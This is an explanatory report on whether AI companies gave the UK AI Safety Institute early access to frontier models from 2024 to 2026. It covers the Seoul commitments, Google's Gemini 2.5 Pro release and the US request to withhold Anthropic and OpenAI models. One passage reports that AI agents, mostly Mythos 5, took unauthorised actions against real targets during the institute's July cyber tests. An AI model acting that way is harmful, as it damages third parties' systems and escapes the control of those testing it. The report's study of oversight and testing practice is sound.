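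Other critics accepted that the companies had not shared their models but doubted that they had ever promised to. One reader of the Center for AI Safety newsletter suspected that journalists had turned the vague Bletchley session into a firm commitment. Another replied that a company that had made no promise would surely have told Politico so, but the companies quoted had not disputed the promise. The newsletter's author then revised its opening to describe the evidence for the promise more clearly.

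The companies' failure to deny a promise is weaker evidence than that reply assumes. They were still negotiating with the institute, and a denial would have publicly contradicted the Prime Minister, so a company might have let the claim stand even if it thought the claim was false. By contrast, a company that had already given the institute a model could have told Politico so without embarrassing anyone, at least once the model was on sale. Clark and Meta's spokesperson instead gave reasons why testing was hard or unnecessary, which would be odd if their companies had already allowed it.

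### What is known about each developer

Google DeepMind has the strongest record for early 2024. It acknowledged working with the institute, and accounts agree that the institute tested Gemini Ultra, although Google is not on record as confirming that test. It is unclear how long the testers had or whether they used the version that went on sale. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned that even a small change to a product can alter its behaviour and undo its safety features, so testing an earlier version may reveal little about a later one.

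It is also unclear whether Google shared every new model. By March it had published test scores for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Anthropic included in its comparison of Claude 3 with rival models. If Hersey was right that the institute had received only two models by 21 June, and they were Gemini Ultra and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then it had not received Gemini 1.5 Pro. That count is unsourced and may have treated related models as one, so it doesn't establish that Google withheld Gemini 1.5 Pro, though it is a reason to ask Google about the model.

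Anthropic almost certainly released Claude 3 without a test by the UK institute. It is unclear whether Anthropic refused one, because no public document shows what the institute requested or when. Anthropic did share Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the institute before the June launch. According to NIST, the American standards agency that housed the US institute, Anthropic also gave both institutes access to an upgraded version for a joint test before releasing it in October.

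The evidence that OpenAI withheld models covers only the first half of 2024. Neither Politico nor Hersey listed it among the companies that had shared a model, and OpenAI gave no public reason. If they were right, the assistant it announced in mid-May reached the public without an early test by the institute. Later that year, OpenAI let the institute test its o1 model before release, as it disclosed in its launch documents, according to TIME. *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024) also lists an OpenAI model among those the institute had tested by November.

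Meta is the company most likely to have withheld its models on principle. Its spokesperson objected to answering to any government but the American one, and no source reports that Meta gave the British institute early access in 2024. In November, *Our First Year*, by the institute's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as "among the companies" that had worked with the institute to test their most advanced models. The word "among" does not rule out Meta, but Ilott and Leung did not name it, and they said they wanted to work with more companies the following year.

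The public accounts contain almost nothing about the other companies at the Bletchley session. Microsoft was one of the firms that pressed for clarity in February, which suggests it expected to be involved in testing, but no report shows that it gave the institute a model or refused to. The accounts contain even less about Amazon, Inflection, Mistral and xAI. The institute had decided to concentrate on the most advanced models, so it may never have asked them for access.

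## Did Google DeepMind break its commitment with Gemini 2.5 Pro?

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a safety report, and gave the institute access only afterwards. For five months it did not disclose whether any government had tested the model. In a public letter on 29 August, 60 parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the commitments it had signed at Seoul the year before. They had a good case about its secrecy over who had tested the model and a weaker one about the late report. The public learned only when the letter came out that the institute had not had early access. That lack of access is the most serious of these failures, but little in the Seoul text forbids it.

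### What Google signed at Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies agreed to them, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. The commitments were voluntary, but the companies made them in their own names, whereas the Bletchley testing statement was the British chair's account of a meeting. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, which has a preamble and eight numbered paragraphs.

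In paragraph I, the companies agree to assess a model's risks at every stage, "including before deploying" it and, "as appropriate, before and during training". The duty to assess risks before deployment is unqualified, but a company can meet it with its own staff. On outside testing, the companies agree only that risk assessments "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate". "As appropriate" lets the company judge when outside results are worth having, and "consider" does not oblige it to arrange any tests. "As appropriate" also leaves much open about the training stage, which is the subject of *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025).

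The text gives three examples of outside evaluators: independent third parties, the companies' "home governments", and other bodies those governments think suitable. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters. Google signed, not Google DeepMind, so the home government is the American one, even though DeepMind is based in London. The British institute could therefore take part as an independent third party or as a body the US government approved. American approval was plausible, since the two countries' institutes had agreed in April 2024 to work together, but the text gives the British institute no right of its own to take part.

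The preamble is firmer on outside testing. In it, the companies affirm their commitment to "implement current best practices", including "internal and external red-teaming" for severe and novel threats. Red-teaming means attacking a model to find out what harm it can be made to do. The preamble does not qualify this commitment with "as appropriate", but it does not require the companies to finish red-teaming before release. It also commits them to "publicly report" what their models can do, their limits, and the uses they are and are not fit for.

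Paragraph VII requires "public transparency" about how a company carries out paragraphs I to VI. A company may withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". It should still share the withheld information with trusted parties such as its home government, again "as appropriate". The exception could reasonably cover the details of a biological weapons test, but it is hard to see how it could cover the name of the organisation that ran the test.

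In paragraph VIII, which matters most in this dispute, the companies agree to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments," take part in assessing the risks of their models. "If at all" applies to the outsiders' involvement, not to the explanation, so a company may answer that no outsider took part but may not decline to answer. The exception for commercial secrets in paragraph VII covers only the first six paragraphs, so it does not apply here.

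The commitments set no deadline for any of these reports, and they define "frontier AI" and "home governments" but not deployment. Google later benefited from both gaps. The commitments clearly applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro, because they cover general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and Google advertised that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins".

The text also doesn't mention giving models to the British institute. Computer Weekly reports in *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* that it asked the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology whether voluntary commitments were enough, given Politico's report that companies had not provided early access. The department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

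### From release to safety report

Google called the version it released on 25 March "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental". *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by the campaign group PauseAI, says anyone could use it for free from that day. TIME reports that Google rolled it out to its hundreds of millions of free users a few days before 3 April. On either account, a very large public had access within about a week. Google wrote on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap".

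Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which a developer usually describes how it built and tested a model. On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the model had been through "pre-release testing", including internal development evaluations and "assurance evaluations", and that model cards were "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that there was no card because the release was "experimental".

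Fortune had also asked whether Google had submitted the model to the British or American institute. The spokesperson did not address the question, according to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 9 April 2025). Nolan and Kahn noted that Google had given the British institute earlier generations of Gemini.

Google published the model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. By then the model was called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview". The safety results in the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) are five automated scores, each a comparison with the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. For instance, the rate at which the model broke content rules in text had fallen by 3.6 percentage points. Google listed the main safety limitations as refusing too often and sounding "preachy". It also listed tests under its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy for detecting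 dangerous capabilities, but gave no results from them.

The card does not mention any tester from outside the company. The closest it comes is Google's statement that people "who sit outside of the model development team" did the assurance evaluations. That describes a separation between teams, and the surrounding text is all about internal bodies, such as the council that made the release decision.

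*Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reported that Google called any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called the model card "meager". He suggested that Google might not have finished its safety tests before the release, or even by mid-April. Alternatively, he said, it might have adopted a policy of withholding results until all its users had the model.

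Google's account fits the policy explanation better, because both the spokesperson and Doshi said that testing came first. But neither gave dates for the dangerous-capability tests, and the card says only that evaluations took place "prior to release", which could mean the experimental release or the preview. Nobody outside Google can therefore tell whether the company knew on 25 March how good the model was at hacking.

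Google replaced the model card with a 17-page version on 28 April, 34 days after the release. The new version reported "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking, and it mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them.

Google published a fuller technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), in late June. It said that the model had not reached any of Google's Critical Capability Levels, the thresholds at which the company thinks a model could raise the risk of severe harm unless the developer takes precautions. The tests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cybersecurity, machine-learning research, and deceptive behaviour by the model itself. The results are reassuring, and there is no evidence that the early release hurt anyone. But they are Google's own conclusions, and the public had the model for more than a month before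 Google published any of them.

### The letter

PauseAI took up the case before the summer. Its *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* set out a timeline of the release and announced a protest for 30 June, with more than 100 people expected. PauseAI's British branch then organised an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, and volunteers emailed their MPs to ask them to sign it.

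PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) had 60 signatories when it came out on 29 August, according to TIME and MLex's *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers* (2025). The page that hosts the letter later listed 63. All 63 are parliamentarians, but only 14 sit in the House of Commons. Another 22 are peers or bishops, including the former defence secretary Lord Browne, and 27 belong to the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. They come from more than ten parties and signed as individuals, not as a committee that could summon Google.

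The signatories accused Google of a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments, citing paragraph VIII. They complained that no safety report accompanied the release, that the later model card lacked "any substantive detail about external evaluations", and that Google had refused to confirm to journalists whether bodies like the institute had taken part. They did not accuse Google of keeping the model from the institute, because they did not know whether it had done so.

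In response to questions from TIME, which had an advance copy of the letter, Google said it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute, but only after the 25 March release. Public discussion has often merged this with the letter's complaints, although the two are based on different texts.

| Charge | Who made it | Closest text |
|---|---|---|
| Google published no safety report at release | The letter; earlier, critics quoted by Nolan and Kahn | Seoul preamble ("publicly report") and paragraph VII ("public transparency"); a 2023 pledge to the White House |
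| Google did not disclose who had tested the model | The letter | Seoul paragraph VIII |
| The institute had no access before release | TIME, from Google's own answer | Seoul paragraph I, where outside results count "as appropriate"; Sunak's June 2023 announcement of "early or priority access" |

### Was the "experimental" release a deployment?

Doshi's defence is relevant to when any duty began. According to TIME, she said that an experimental rollout is meant to release a model in a limited way, gather feedback and improve the model before its production launch, when Google would publish the card. She also said Google had already run safety tests. She was therefore defending the delay in publishing the report rather than a delay in testing, and her reported remarks do not include a claim that the model was not deployed.

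The signatories answered the broader argument anyway, saying that a system anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense". They had good reason to press the point, because Paragraph I commits companies to assessing risks before deployment. If an experimental release did not count as deployment, a company could release an untested model to millions of people and not have to assess its risks until it dropped the experimental label.

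Google's practice has some merit. Google kept the model's weights, so it could correct or withdraw the model at any time. Early versions also change quickly. Google released a new version on 6 May, so a long report in March would have described a model that was the latest for only six weeks. The Bishop of Oxford, Steven Croft, who signed the letter, compared the release to a car manufacturer asking the public to report when the brakes fail. The comparison is a little unfair, because Google, unlike a carmaker, can change its product for every user at once.

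But "limited" is a poor description of a free release to hundreds of millions of people. Google's documents also weaken the distinction between an experimental model and a finished one. The benchmark scores in the April card for the "Preview" came from the experimental version of 25 March. In a footnote to a later edition, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, Google explained that it now called the original "Preview" model "Experimental (03-25)". So Google changed the label between 25 March and 16 April without changing the model. If Google had finished its tests, as it said, it could have published the same card on the day of the release.

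Google also planned a limited release for a more powerful variant, 2.5 Pro Deep Think. According to SecurityBrief US, it said it was taking "extra time" for safety evaluations and would give the variant to trusted testers before making it widely available. Few people would call that testing stage deployment. The March release, by contrast, was public from the start. If the definition of deployment depended on how a company labels a release, each company could decide when its own promises apply. The signatories' definition is better, though Google never agreed to it.

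### Was a report due on the day?

The missing report drew the most attention, but it is hard to call it a breach of the Seoul text, because "publicly report" has no deadline and Google did eventually report. One critic made this objection in an online discussion when the letter appeared, adding that Meta and xAI had done far worse. Another commentator replied that people take a promise to inform the public to mean informing them in time to be useful, which naturally means by the time they can use the model. A company that wanted two months' grace could have written that into the commitment.

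That reply describes the purpose of the commitment well, but under a strict same-day rule, a company facing a fixed launch date might rush its tests to have a report ready. Someone in the same discussion suggested a month's grace, and Google would narrowly have missed that deadline too. Its first card came within the month, but the version with the dangerous-capability results came a few days after the month ended.

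Google had made a more specific promise at the White House in July 2023, when it and other companies committed to publishing a report for every major public release more powerful than the current state of the art. The reports were to cover safety evaluations, including those for dangerous capabilities where it was responsible to publish them, and the results of adversarial testing. The card of 16 April had automated safety scores but no results from dangerous-capability or adversarial tests, so its content fell short of that promise. Google had also accepted a voluntary G7 code in October 2023 that called for public reporting. The parliamentarians based their case on the Seoul commitments, which were made at a summit Britain co-hosted.

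Google's delay was not unusual. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February without a report and published one 22 days later, the same interval as Google's. xAI released Grok 4 in July and had published nothing about its safety by the end of August. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group had focused on Google because DeepMind is in London. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, blamed the pressure on companies to be first, which is much what Clifford had predicted to MPs in 2023. None of this excuses Google, but it suggests that by 2025 the companies treated the timing of a report as their own choice, which the Seoul text allowed.

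### Who had tested the model?

The letter's strongest complaint is about undisclosed testers. In its background paper, PauseAI also treated this as the clearer breach, arguing that Google had violated the "spirit" of paragraph I but had "explicitly" violated paragraph VIII.

The record supports the second half of that judgement. In April, when Fortune asked whether the British or American institute had received the model, Google did not answer. Its first model card did not mention outside testing. The second mentioned outside testers but did not identify them or indicate whether any worked for a government. PauseAI found that none of the technical reports Google published up to June named the testers or indicated whether governments had been involved. Google named some of the testers to a magazine in August, after 60 parliamentarians had signed a letter about the issue.

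Google could have made two arguments from the text. Paragraph VIII has no deadline, so an explanation in August might still count. It also refers to assessing "their AI models and systems" in general, so a company might claim that one standing description of how it works with outsiders is enough, without a list for each model.

The lack of a deadline might excuse publishing the card a few weeks late, but it is a weak excuse for not answering a journalist's direct question when one word would have been enough. The argument that a general description is enough is stronger, because paragraph VIII does not include the words "for each model". But even a general description would have to make clear whether governments take part, and the phrase "third-party external testers" does not. Google does not appear to have claimed that the information was secret, and that claim would have been hard to defend,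 since it gave out the names in August. Google therefore did not meet its commitment in paragraph VIII from April to August.

### Did the institute have a right to early access?

A Google spokesperson replied to the letter in near-identical statements to TIME and Fortune. "We’re fulfilling our public commitments, including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments," the spokesperson told TIME. The spokesperson added that Google's development process includes "rigorous safety checks" by the institute and other outside testers, and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through them too. The spokesperson also told Fortune that the company stood by its testing and reporting (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

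Google's separate answer to TIME rules out what most readers would take this statement to mean, that the institute had checked the model before its public release. The two statements are compatible only if "development" continues after the release, which is how Doshi described the experimental stage. By that reasoning, a safety test in April or May could count as testing before deployment because it came before the production version in June, even though the public could already use the model.

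TIME's report also names Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis among the outside experts who received the model, but doesn't say when they received it. The evidence suggests that if the institute had to wait for access, the others did too. Google mentioned only internal evaluations when it described its pre-release testing in April, and it mentioned no outside testers in the first model card. This evidence is inconclusive because Google had already left outside testers out of its public documents.

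The answer matters for paragraph I. If one of the private testers had the model before 25 March, Google could say that it had considered outside results and chosen its evaluators, as the text allows. If none did, Google released what it called its most intelligent model without any outside results to consider. It would then have to argue that outside evaluation was not "appropriate" for such a model, which would be difficult because it had also affirmed external red-teaming as best practice. Even then, the breach would be that no outside tester had the model, because the Seoul commitments do not entitle the British institute in particular to anything.

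A better source for the claim that Google broke a commitment is Sunak's June 2023 announcement, which said that Google DeepMind and two other companies had committed to "early or priority access". Access after release could still be "priority" access, so Google may not have broken that commitment either. The Bletchley testing statement also gives the institute no right of access. Google may have promised more in a private agreement with the institute, in which case that agreement would decide whether Google broke its commitment.

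Google departed from its own practice and from what ministers had told Parliament the companies had agreed to. It had almost certainly let the institute test Gemini Ultra before release in early 2024, so it had already dealt with the practical and legal problems that other companies gave as reasons for delay. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's cooperation had been the government's best evidence that voluntary access worked.

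### What the signatories asked for

The letter ends with three requests. Google should define deployment as the point when the public can use a model. It should publish a timeline for the safety reports on all its future models. For each release, it should state which government agencies and independent organisations tested the model, and exactly when.

PauseAI UK's page records no reply from Hassabis or Google. Google did respond to the press, but its statement did not address the definition of deployment or offer a timeline. Under its policy in the April card, which had not changed, Google would publish one detailed technical report per model family, after the family became generally available, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities at "regular cadences". Bankston had already pointed out a weakness in that policy. A company can retrain a released model for coding or cybersecurity,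 and the new version may behave quite differently from the one in the family report.

Google has since published a report devoted to dangerous capabilities for a later model, the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, which describes a structured risk assessment under Google's framework. The signatories wanted this kind of report, but they had also wanted a date for it in advance. The card for the next version, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), carries a notice that cards "may be updated from time-to-time". This lets Google add new results, but it also lets Google repeat what it did in April 2025, when it published a thin card and added the important findings later.

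Google met about half of the signatories' request for names and dates for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It identified the institute and three other testers, but on timing it said only that the institute's work began after 25 March. It did not disclose whether the institute received the March or the May version, how long the tests lasted, or whether they changed anything before the production launch.

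## Why were new American models withheld from the institute in September 2026?

The most likely reason is that the White House wanted American agencies to examine the models before a foreign government did. If so, this differs from the case of Gemini 2.5 Pro, where Google seems to have decided the timing by itself. The institute's director acknowledged in writing that it had not received Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, but the accounts of a White House request come from anonymous sources.

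### June: Washington cuts off foreign users

On 2 June 2026 the White House published an executive order on AI and security. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the London defence think tank RUSI, the order provides for voluntary previews of certain powerful models, with the US government getting access before any other "trusted partner".

A week later Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of vetted organisations that defend computer systems. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute had tested both before launch (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

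On 12 June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Researchers at Amazon had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls of its kind. The order came too late to affect the institute's tests before launch, but its wording also covered an allied government's testers.

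The US government lifted the controls on 30 June but continued to influence who got access to Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model returned first to a set of American organisations, with the government's approval, and the company was coordinating with the government on access for others, including partners abroad. In the same announcement, Anthropic promised US agencies "expanded early access" to any model that materially advanced capabilities relevant to national security, but made no such promise to Britain.

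By early August the administration had agreed a voluntary framework with the companies for reviewing frontier models. It did not plan to publish the framework, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). The public therefore does not know which models the framework covers, which "trusted partners" get early access, or whether the British institute is one of them.

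### Mythos 5.1

On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer restrictions, to approved partners only. The company's announcement described Mythos 5.1 as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The Financial Times then reported that the institute had not received Mythos 5.1 before launch, but comparable American bodies had.

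TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeats the FT's claim that this was the first time a major model had been kept from the institute before launch. That is wrong, because Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro before sharing it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* claims only that Anthropic had not left the institute out before, which overlooks Claude 3 in March 2024. Anthropic had cooperated regularly since then, and it gave no public reason for withholding Mythos 5.1.

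The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, addressed the matter that month in a letter to Liam Byrne MP, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. On 7 September Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete that the committee had been trying since July to arrange a meeting with the institute, but did not mention Mythos 5.1.

De Zoete wrote that Anthropic had "made clear at the time of the release" that no organisation outside the United States had the model. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes him as adding that the institute was in daily conversation with companies, including Anthropic, and had long-standing arrangements to test their models. He also noted that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Mint quotes another passage, in which he said the institute could test "a range of models that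 represent industry-wide capability jumps". The institute could test a range of models and still miss an important one.

By de Zoete's account, the institute was one of many foreign organisations denied access, and the European Union's experience is consistent with this. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 in the same month, after long talks, but did not have Mythos 5.1. In the passages the press quoted, de Zoete did not explain why Anthropic had excluded organisations outside the United States or whether anyone in Washington had asked it to.

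Nationality alone does not explain why the models were withheld. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) points out that Anthropic had also limited Mythos 5 to selected American organisations after the June controls, yet the institute tested it. Something must have changed over the summer, or Anthropic must have stopped making an exception for Britain.

One possible cause is that AI agents with open internet access acted against real targets during the institute's own tests in July. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions. Anthropic accepted that failures in security controls and in the model's behaviour had contributed, and it paused some outside cyber evaluations. It might well have hesitated to give the same testers a stronger successor. But Anthropic has not offered this as a reason, and the explanation fits poorly with the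 report that American bodies received Mythos 5.1.

British officials told the Financial Times anonymously that they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American AI companies that were falling into line with the Trump administration. But the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI began to release it, two days after Mythos 5.1. That test was the best evidence at that point against a general policy of withholding models, and the Cabinet Office cited it when journalists asked about Anthropic.

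### The White House request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the part of the White House responsible for cybersecurity policy. On 22 September Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Andy Burnham was in New York that day to meet Trump, and during the trip he argued that the institute should have a leading role in AI regulation and safety.

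Politico cited two anonymous sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior US administration official, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The White House did not immediately reply to either outlet. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and Anthropic declined to comment to Politico. The request to withhold the models was probably real, since officials of both governments described it and the American official defended it. Its exact wording and date are less certain.

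It is also unclear which models the request covered. ITPro linked it to the three models of 22 September, while other accounts refer only to the companies' new or newest models. The companies had already launched all three before Politico published its report. If the request covered them, the institute lost its chance to test them before launch. It may also have lost access to versions without safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot get.

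The American official told Politico that the models were withheld because the White House wanted to review them and make sure American systems were secure before partners received them, and because the companies were American. The official described the request as existing policy for "every new frontier model that comes out".

The security reason makes sense for models that are good at finding software flaws, because whoever has such a model first can repair weaknesses before anyone else exploits them. That justifies a head start for American agencies, but it is a weaker reason to keep the model from an ally's testers for long, because the two countries run much of the same software and would benefit from each other's findings.

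The argument from nationality is close to Meta's in 2024, and the Bletchley phrase "developed within their countries" gives it the same partial support.

The claim about existing policy is harder to accept as it stands, because the institute had tested three recent American models, Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, before release. The claim could still be true if American agencies had seen each of those models first. Under such a policy, the institute can still test a model before release if the American review ends in time. If the review lasts until launch day, the institute gets no pre-deployment access, even though nobody has formally refused it. The reports do not mention a time limit for the review.

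Reporters also disagree about whether the request explains why Mythos 5.1 was withheld. Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of Politico's story, says only that Anthropic appeared to have accepted the request so far. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, which draws on the Telegraph, says the request led Anthropic to stop British officials from reviewing the model.

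That explanation is right only if the White House made the request before 1 September, and the reports do not date it. Anthropic's announcement of the model also supports this explanation, because the company said it was working with the US government to extend access to more American and international partners. Anthropic had therefore accepted that Washington would help decide when foreigners received Mythos 5.1, whether or not anyone had mentioned the institute by name. The administration was probably the reason, though neither it nor Anthropic has publicly confirmed this.

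### How this differed from a company's own reluctance

In 2024 the obstacles came mostly from the companies, which worried about leaks, delays and the practical difficulty of testing. Britain could address these concerns by offering guarantees about logging, testing faster or negotiating better terms, and within months of Politico's first report Anthropic was sharing a model before launch. These measures don't help if a company is willing to share a model but its own government objects.

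Anthropic seems to have been willing to give pre-release access for most of the previous two years. In September 2025, according to Ticong, it said that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, in versions it never released, along with internal security information, and that their findings had led it to change its defences. A company that ends this access loses free work by expert testers, so it needs a reason to do so.

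A government request also affects several companies at once. In 2024 Google DeepMind's cooperation made the companies that held back look worse. If the White House asks every leading American developer to wait, none of them gains an advantage by cooperating with Britain or is embarrassed by a rival that does.

The companies formally still had a choice, because the White House had made a request rather than issued an order. Politico described them as caught between shutting out a well-resourced institute and displeasing the administration. The June controls showed how the administration could respond to a company that displeased it. RUSI had written that summer that "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded".

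Anthropic was especially exposed because the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk and blacklisted it from military contracts. RUSI thought a company in that position had little leverage to refuse early access. This may be why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute in the same week that OpenAI released a model the institute had already tested, but there is no direct evidence for this explanation.

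The two kinds of reluctance can overlap. RUSI noted that being one of Washington's trusted partners may be worth more commercially than staying outside, so a company may comply partly out of self-interest. It could also use an official request as an excuse for a decision it wanted to make anyway. Outsiders cannot check whether the rules required a particular model to go to US agencies first, because the American framework is unpublished.

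Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a London policy organisation, expected the change to last. TNW quotes him calling the Mythos 5.1 decision "just the start of what is to come". He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that any British strategy relying on the institute for more than two years was "unserious". Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thought the change was bad for safety generally because he believed the British institute had more capacity than its American counterpart, in which case American review would not fully replace a British test.

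### October: access "retained"

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had changed course after lobbying by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Speaking at Imperial College London the next day, Narayan said the government had been working with Washington and the companies "to retain access" to the most powerful models before their release. He mentioned talks at the UN General Assembly and at a meeting of AI developers that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland.

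Narayan's word "retain" implies that Britain never lost its access. LBC, however, described a "ban" that the White House had reversed, and the Bloomberg story in NDTV Profit described the end of a policy that had required White House approval first. The Indian Express notes that ministers have never confirmed a wider loss, so officially the only gap was the one de Zoete had acknowledged. This fits the government's usual reticence. In June the minister in the Lords had declined to discuss American export decisions, and in January Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, had told an MP that the government gives no "running commentary" on models being tested.

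Narayan said the institute was now evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". Argon is Google's, and reports of the White House request named only OpenAI and Anthropic, so its inclusion does not show that the institute had received any models those two companies had held back. Narayan named no other model and did not say whether the tests covered Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 or the new GPT-6 models.

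Argon is also an imperfect example of access before release. Google had announced it on 30 September, 12 days before the speech, and was already providing it to a group of trusted cyber defenders, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. Wider release was still to come, so the tests could count as early for the general public but not for those first users. Google also said it was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access before release, so Argon may have reached the institute under the arrangement the American official had described, in which Washington gets access first.

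In the remarks that the press reported, Narayan did not say whether American review would still come first in future. If it does, "retained" access could mean only that US agencies had finished with the current models, and the institute would face the same wait for the next ones. The Telegraph and Bloomberg both described a real reversal, which may be right, but Narayan's words fit either account.

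Asked how long the arrangement might last, the minister said that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He was nonetheless "very confident" that recent talks with another government meant the institute would be able to test the latest generation of models, though he did not cite a written agreement.

### Access after October

The best later evidence comes from the institute's Zero Energy results of 1 December. One of the two models in them was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version of the model the institute had tested before release in September. The institute had Astra without safeguards, so OpenAI was still giving it deep access to recent models. This evidence does not show how long before release the access began, or whether American agencies had the model first.

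The closest parallel to the September refusal is Claude Mythos 5.2, the next model in Anthropic's restricted line, which the company had released by 25 November. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, describes the model's users as vetted organisations that apply through verification programmes, without limiting them to American ones. That is looser than the wording of 1 September and would let a British security team apply. The page does not show whether the institute tested the model before launch, because companies seldom list government testers on product pages.

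## How often has the institute tested models before release?

Between June 2024 and September 2026, companies or officials confirmed that the institute had tested at least 14 frontier models and products before release. Eight came from Anthropic, five from OpenAI and one from Google. These confirmed cases probably make early testing look more regular than it was, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Mythos 5.1 look more exceptional than they were, because companies have a reason to announce that they gave the institute access but seldom mention that they withheld it.

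### The official totals

The government usually gives a single total for the models the institute has tested. In November 2024 Ilott and Leung put the number evaluated in its first year at 16. On 28 October 2025 Narayan gave the total as "over 30" in a written answer in Hansard. The figure was still "more than 30" in a 2026 article for the think tank CEPA, published after the July attack on the software platform Hugging Face. By the end of that year the total had probably passed 40, because the institute had tested more than a dozen models released after Narayan's answer.

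These totals include models that were already on sale, so they don't measure how often companies gave early access. When an MP asked Narayan about making tests before deployment compulsory, he replied that the institute evaluates models "both pre and post deployment", but he did not give a figure for each.

The first-year total of 16 models doesn't show how many the institute tested before release. Five were already public when it tested them in April 2024. Outsiders can name only three that it had probably tested before release by the time Ilott and Leung wrote: Gemini Ultra, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI's o1, released that December, may have been a fourth. Even if none of the three was among the five tested in April, half of the 16 remain unaccounted for.

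The institute can test a public model without the developer's cooperation, so its total could rise even in a year when every company refused early access. Nobody has published a count of the frontier models released in the same period, so the total also doesn't show what share of them the institute tested.

It is unclear what counts as one model. The institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 before its launch in June 2026 and again on 28 July, in the cyber tests that went wrong. According to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, the configuration tested in July was not commercially available. Both tests needed Anthropic's help, but only the first was early access.

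### The joint tests of 2024

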